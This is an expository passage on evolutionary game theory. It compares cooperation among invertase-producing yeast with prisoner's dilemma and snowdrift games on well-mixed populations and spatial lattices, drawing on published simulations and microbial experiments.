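These experiments show why the share of cooperators is not always enough to predict what will happen to a population. In cultures that are too small, producers become a larger share of the population, but the population still dies out because too few producers are left to feed each other.

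### Producers that keep more of their sugar

If producers survive because they keep one per cent of the sugar they make, keeping more should help them. In Gore's model with a cost of 0.01, raising the amount kept from 1 to 2 per cent increases the equilibrium share of producers from 10 to 24 per cent. Keeping 5 per cent raises that share to 72 per cent, and above about 6.5 per cent non-producers can no longer invade.

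Raj and Saini (2024) may have observed this in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*. They started six cultures in sucrose with equal numbers of producers and non-producers. Producers fell to about 30 per cent of the cells after one day, but made up about 70 per cent in all six cultures after 200 generations. The evolved producers competed much better against the original non-producers than their ancestors had, although they grew no faster than those ancestors when alone.

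All six lines of producers had extra copies of regions containing genes for sugar transporters, the proteins that carry glucose and fructose into the cell. Three also had extra copies of the region containing *SUC2*. Raj and Saini conclude that the producers were catching more of their own sugar before it escaped. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the genes and did not measure how much sugar the cells kept. Producers that evolved without non-producers improved by a similar amount, so the change may be an adaptation to living on sucrose rather than a defence against being exploited.

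A more direct test used a strain that starts out in a prisoner's dilemma. The non-producers in many earlier experiments, including those of Gore's group, could barely grow on sucrose alone. In *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve*, Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024) instead deleted *SUC2* from a strain that can also take up sucrose and digest it slowly inside the cell. These non-producers beat producers over a single day at every starting proportion tested, from under 1 per cent producers to 90 per cent. Rare producers declined, so by the invasion test this was a prisoner's dilemma.

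Lindsay and colleagues then let the two types evolve together for about 100 generations. Producers fell from 10 to about 6 per cent of the population and then held steady. They did so by making more invertase, although exploited cells might be expected to make less. The researchers also engineered a strain to overproduce the enzyme, and it kept its share of the population when grown with non-producers, while ordinary producers declined.

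Overproduction seems to help in two ways. Non-producers normally take in less sugar than producers do and use it more efficiently, but a flood of sugar makes both types wasteful and narrows that gap. The extra glucose also switches on one of the overproducer's transporter genes, so the cell catches a larger share of what it makes. The evidence for each mechanism is fairly good:

- At a very low sucrose concentration, where yeast wastes little sugar, overproducers lost their advantage over ordinary producers.
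- Overproduction stopped being an advantage in cells with only one transporter gene, which could not increase their uptake in the same way.

Payoffs in yeast therefore depend on the cells' genes as well as their environment. A mutation that changes how much sugar a cell makes or catches also changes the payoffs, so a population that begins in a prisoner's dilemma can evolve out of it. The students in Lausanne, by contrast, could not change their payoffs.

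### Is making invertase really cooperation?

Tarnita and Traulsen argue in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (2025) that biologists should never have expected a prisoner's dilemma here. The standard equation for evolving populations assumes that the two types would grow equally well without the game. On sucrose, producers grow faster than non-producers even when producers are rare and have only their own sugar. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the interactions have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, yet both types survive as long as the cooperators' own growth rate is more than 25 per cent higher than the defectors'. Tarnita and Traulsen think that words such as "cooperator" lead researchers to expect a dilemma that may not exist.

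This is partly a disagreement about how to count the producer's private advantage. Gore's model already includes it in S, which is why S is higher than P. Counted this way, the advantage makes the game a snowdrift game, in which coexistence is expected. But Tarnita and Traulsen want models to track the number of cells as well as the proportions of each type, and the extinctions in Sanchez and Gore's flasks support this. MacLean and colleagues questioned whether an action should be called cooperative when more of it leaves everyone worse off.

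It is also unclear whether wild yeast plays either game. In 2009 Gore suggested that differences in the number of invertase genes among wild strains might reflect the kind of coexistence he had seen in the laboratory. In *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, Bozdag and Greig (2014) tested 110 strains from natural habitats for invertase production, 80 of them from a wild relative of baker's yeast that lives on oak and maple trees. If non-producers survive by exploiting producers, the two should be found in the same places, but all 110 strains made invertase.

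Only three strains had extra invertase genes, and all three came from palm nectar, which is rich in sucrose. In an earlier survey of 91 strains, mostly from human food and drink, eleven made no invertase, and seven of those came from olive processing or human faeces, where sucrose is scarce. Bozdag and Greig conclude that yeast adapts to the local supply of sucrose and that cheating has little to do with the variation. Two non-producers from wine, where producers are also common, fit the cheating explanation better. Still, if even a tenth of wild yeast were non-producers, the chance of finding none in 110 independent samples would be about 1 in 100,000.

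## Simulated neighbours on a grid: when clustering helps cooperators

Many organisms interact mainly with their neighbours, unlike yeast in a shaken flask, where any cell can use sugar from any other, or animals in the usual hawk-dove calculation, which assumes that each is equally likely to meet every other. Researchers have simulated such populations by placing players on a grid, or *lattice*. Letting players interact only with their neighbours helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma but often harms them in the snowdrift game.

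### How the simulation works

Imagine a large chessboard with one cooperator or one defector on every square. Opposite edges join up, so nobody sits at the edge of the board. Each player plays its neighbours, either the four that share a side with its square or all eight that a chess king could reach. Hauert, in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, uses a board of 100 by 100 squares, four neighbours and these steps:

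1. The computer picks a player at random and works out its payoff from games with all its neighbours.
2. It picks one of those neighbours at random and works out that neighbour's payoff in the same way.
3. If the neighbour earned more, the first player adopts the neighbour's choice, with a probability proportional to the difference. Otherwise nothing changes.

The computer repeats these steps until the share of cooperators settles. The third step can represent imitation, or a death followed by a neighbour's offspring filling the empty site. In a large population where everyone neighbours everyone else, the same rule gives the well-mixed results: no cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, and a share of 1 − *c*/(2*b* − *c*) in the snowdrift game.

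### Compact clusters in the prisoner's dilemma

A lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma loses *c* to every neighbour and soon disappears. Cooperators in a cluster also receive gifts from each other, so they can earn more than the defectors around them. Whether the cluster grows depends on its border, where the two types compete for squares.

Suppose each player has eight neighbours, a gift is worth 400 and giving costs 40. A cooperator on a straight border has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and earns 5 × (400 − 40) − 3 × 40 = 1,680. The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 400 = 1,200, so the cooperators tend to advance. If giving cost 100, as it does for Rose and Bill, both would earn 1,200 and neither side would have an advantage.

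But straight borders don't last. A cooperator at the corner of a square cluster has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 880, while a nearby defector earns 1,200. According to EvoLudo, when cooperators can only just survive, the border becomes ragged as they advance, and defectors break in and cut off small clusters. Clusters that grow often split in two, and those that shrink usually die out.

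The cost must therefore be lower than the straight border suggests. *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations* (Fu, Nowak and Hauert, 2010) reports that cooperators with eight neighbours die out when *c* exceeds about 0.15*b*. With four neighbours, Hauert's limit is about 0.07*b*. For a gift worth 400, the limits are costs of about 60 and 28, so cooperators would die out on both grids in Rose and Bill's game.

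Doebeli and Hauert give a rough argument for a limit more favourable to cooperators. While cooperators are rare, each has about one cooperating neighbour out of four, so it receives *b* once, loses *c* four times, and should gain if *b* is greater than 4*c*. They restate this condition as *c*/(*b* − *c*) < 0.2, but that requires *b* to be greater than 6*c*. Both conditions are looser than the one found in Hauert's simulations, where cooperators survived only when *b* was more than about 14*c*.

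Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, uses a similar rule, *b* > *ck*, where *k* is the number of neighbours, to determine when evolution favours cooperation in a finite population. Evolution favours cooperation in this sense if a single new cooperator is more likely to take over the whole population than it would be if both types did equally well. The rule doesn't give the cost at which cooperators die out on a grid.

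Fu and colleagues placed a small square of cooperators in a population of defectors to see whether it would spread. When the cost of cooperating was low, the square grew into one large cluster, and at higher costs it broke into compact pieces. Near the highest cost cooperators could withstand, a cluster needed about 60 members to survive. At every cost where cooperators survived, at least three quarters of a typical cooperator's neighbours were also cooperators.

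This line of research grew quickly after 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May published simulations with a stricter rule, under which each player copies the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. A player scores 1 for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. These payoffs lie on the boundary between the two games, because a player facing a defector scores 0 whether it cooperates or defects.

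With eight neighbours, cooperation in this model drops abruptly when T reaches about 5/3. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, found that above this value only solid rectangular blocks of at least three by three cooperators keep cooperation going. The scores show why the size of a block matters:

- **Three by three:** The centre scores 8, and a defector beside the block touches at most three cooperators, so it scores about 5 when T is 5/3. All the other cooperators border the centre, so they copy it and keep cooperating.
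- **Two by three:** The best-placed cooperators score only 5. Once T exceeds 5/3, the defectors at the middle of the long sides score more than 5, and the whole block copies them.

This fits Segovia-Martin's conclusion that cooperation drops because smaller arrangements break up, not because the large blocks stop growing.

### Thin branches in the snowdrift game

In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli reported in *Nature* that a grid usually hurts cooperators in the snowdrift game, even though its payoffs favour cooperation more than those of the prisoner's dilemma. The table compares the two games on one scale, using the limits from Hauert's chapter and from Fu and colleagues.

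| | Prisoner's dilemma: highest *c*/*b* at which cooperators survive | Snowdrift game: highest *c*/*b* at which cooperators survive |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | They never survive | 1 |
| Grid, four neighbours | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Grid, eight neighbours | 0.15 | 0.88 |

If getting home is worth 300 and each player on the grid has eight neighbours, shovellers die out once the work costs more than about 262. At that cost, 22 per cent of a well-mixed population would still shovel. At moderate costs some shovellers remain on the grid, but their share is often at least ten percentage points lower than in a well-mixed population. The grid helps shovellers only when the work costs less than about 55.

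Cooperators on a grid can survive at a much higher cost in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma, just as they can in a well-mixed population. The cost limits that Fu and colleagues report therefore don't support their suggestion that space seems to reverse this order and make cooperation easier to establish in the prisoner's dilemma. Only the effect of adding the grid differs in direction between the two games, and it could hardly have harmed cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, since a well-mixed population there has no cooperators.

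A grid increases cooperation over a similar range of costs in both games. With eight neighbours, the cost must be below about 15 per cent of the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma and about 18 per cent in the snowdrift game. Above those levels, the grid makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma and reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game.

The reduction occurs because the best reply in the snowdrift game is to do the opposite of what one's neighbours do, which is also what protects cooperators in a well-mixed population. With the drivers' payoffs, a lone shoveller among eight idlers earns 8 × 100 = 800, while each idler next to it earns 300. The shoveller survives and its neighbours start to copy it. Fu and colleagues found that the size of the first cluster does not affect its chances in this game, because a single cooperator can survive whenever a larger group can.

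Cooperators therefore spread in thin branches instead of compact clusters. Each shoveller in a line one square wide has two shovelling neighbours and six idle ones, and earns 1,000. An idler beside a single line touches three shovellers and earns 900. But an idler in a one-square gap between two parallel lines touches six and earns 1,800, so the shovellers on both sides tend to copy it. Branches can spread into areas with no other shovellers, but they do badly when they grow close together.

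A simple calculation shows how this lowers the total. In a well-mixed population, shovellers and idlers earn the same when half the population shovels. If only a quarter of a shoveller's neighbours also shovel, shovellers average 125 per game, and idlers earn the same when about 42 per cent of their neighbours shovel. Both proportions can hold only if about 36 per cent of the population shovels. If three quarters of a shoveller's neighbours shovelled, as they might in a compact cluster, earnings would be equal with 70 per cent of the population shovelling. These numbers are only a guide, because equal average earnings don't guarantee a stable grid.

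The simulations follow this pattern. In Fu and colleagues' results, if getting home is worth 300, cooperators have mostly cooperating neighbours when the cost is below about 145 and mostly defecting neighbours when it is higher. Near the upper limit, most clusters contain only one or two cooperators. In Hauert's example with four neighbours, about 20 per cent of players cooperate, half the share in a well-mixed population.

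*Cooperate with thy neighbour?* (Taylor and Day, 2004), a commentary on the 2004 article, describes round clusters in the prisoner's dilemma and exposed "fingers" in the snowdrift game. It places the change between the two shapes at the point where the cost of shovelling equals the benefit. This can't be right for two drivers facing a deepening drift, because shovellers on the grid die out before the cost reaches the benefit, and a higher cost only makes their position worse. The round clusters appear in games like Rose and Bill's when the cost of giving is low.

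### Who replaces whom

According to EvoLudo, the contrast between the games is very robust. It holds on square, triangular and hexagonal grids, and whether players update one at a time or all at once. Fu and colleagues found similar results when players sometimes copied a neighbour who had earned less.

The result is more sensitive to how players replace each other. In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, Hauert (2006) compared the imitation rule with two others. Under *birth–death* updating, a player with a high payoff is more likely to reproduce, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under *death–birth* updating, a random player dies first, and its neighbours then compete for the empty square.

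One of his examples is a volunteer's dilemma in groups of five, where one volunteer is enough and volunteering costs a sixteenth of the benefit. Half of a well-mixed population volunteers. On a grid, the share falls to about a third under the imitation rule but rises well above half under both other rules. Across all the snowdrift-type games he simulated, the harm from the grid almost vanished under death–birth updating.

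Hauert explains this by looking at which players compete. Under the imitation and birth–death rules, a cooperator competes with a defector next door, whose payoff it has just raised. Under the death–birth rule, the rivals are usually separated by an empty square, so the cooperator hasn't helped its rival. The same difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where, for one set of payoffs, cooperators made up about a third of the population under imitation, 18 per cent under birth–death and 90 per cent under death–birth.

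Letting players mix their choices also changes the level of cooperation on a grid, though not in a well-mixed population. In EvoLudo's simulations of such players, the average probability of cooperating was about 10 per cent on a grid when everyone updated at once, compared with 30 per cent in a well-mixed population. With the same payoffs but one player updating at a time, it rose above the well-mixed level. The timing of updates therefore determined whether the grid raised or lowered cooperation, although it had made little difference with fixed cooperators and defectors.

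These results suggest that space in the snowdrift game harms individuals that always cooperate and compete directly with the neighbours they help, unless helping requires little sacrifice. They weaken the broader claim that space harms cooperation in this game. The narrower claim covers many plausible cases, but a biologist would need to know how a species reproduces and spreads before applying it.

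### Networks, signals and changing games

Most real neighbourhoods are less regular than a square grid. Doebeli and Hauert's review cites simulations in which cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma survived over a wider range of costs when each player's neighbours were chosen at random from the whole population. This is puzzling because compact clusters are harder to form on such a network. *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, however, reports simulations of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperators did better on a square grid than on random networks with the same number of neighbours. Whether a grid favours cooperators more than a random network therefore seems to depend on other details of the model.

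Players who respond to their opponents can do well on a grid even in the snowdrift game. According to Doebeli and Hauert, earlier simulations found that space helps strategies like the retaliator. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) adds costly signals that players can use to decide how to treat each other. On a 40 by 40 grid, cooperation rose substantially in both games. Neighbours came to interpret the signals common in their area similarly, which made cooperative partners easier to identify. The benefit came from these local conventions, not from clusters of players who always cooperate.

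*Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* notes that the conditions that favour cooperation in snowdrift games are still less well understood for spatial populations than for well-mixed ones. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) found that competition between groups could rescue cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma when the groups were arranged in space. It left the equivalent snowdrift game for later work because that game is much more complicated.

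A change that helps cooperation in one game can therefore fail to help in the other, and space is not the only example. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) studied players who move between games with different payoffs. Moving between games allowed cooperation to evolve in the donation game, the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Rose and Bill play, but could inhibit it in the snowdrift game. Lowering the reward for mutual cooperation in one of the games players moved between hindered cooperation in the donation game but could favour it in the snowdrift game.

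### What happens in real populations

Hauert's chapter compares the spatial snowdrift game with the behaviour of two animals. Meerkats very commonly give alarm calls, which have a low cost to the caller. Musk oxen fight over the chance to breed, where giving way has a high cost, and their fights often escalate. Hauert considers both consistent with a model in which space promotes cooperation when the cost of cooperating is low and reduces it when the cost is high. But a well-mixed snowdrift game also predicts more cooperation when the cost is low, so these examples are not evidence that space affects cooperation.

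Fu and colleagues propose a test for microbes, in which compact patches of cooperators would indicate a prisoner's dilemma and thin branches a snowdrift game. The test could only work when the burden of cooperating is fairly high, because when it is low, both games produce one large cluster. It also assumes that microbes replace each other roughly as the simulated players do.

Yeast experiments seem to contradict the grid model. In the 2010 conference abstract *Games microbes play*, Jeff Gore stated that spatial structure always helped cooperation in his snowdrift experiments, which he noted disagreed with Hauert and Doebeli. The abstract contains no measurements. Producers did make up a much larger share of the yeast on MacLean and colleagues' agar plates than in Sanchez and Gore's shaken liquid, which fits his statement. But the strains and growing conditions also differed, so space may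 not be the reason.

Cooperators also do better in experiments on spreading populations. *Range expansions favor the evolution of cooperation in an experimental microbial metapopulation* reports that yeast cooperators became more common at the front of an expanding population and could outrun an invading wave of defectors. Quanta Magazine's *On the Microbial Frontier, Cooperation Thrives* (2013) similarly describes clumps of cooperating microbes outgrowing clumps of defectors, even though defectors win when the two are thoroughly mixed.

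These experiments don't directly test the 2004 result, because cells at an expanding front grow into empty space, whereas every square on Hauert and Doebeli's grid is always full. Doebeli and Hauert cite work showing that empty squares greatly reduce competition between neighbouring cooperators. A spreading colony may therefore avoid the competition that hurts cooperators on the full grid.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. In the yeast payoffs calculated earlier with a cost of 0.10, a non-producer among producers grew about 11 per cent better than a producer would. The corresponding gap in the drivers' game is 50 per cent. On a grid with eight neighbours, space helps cooperators when the gap is below about 10 per cent, so Gore's yeast may have been close to the range where the grid model also predicts a benefit, although yeast payoffs differ from the drivers' in other ways.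 A fairer test would compare the same strains on a surface and in shaken liquid at increasing costs of cooperation.
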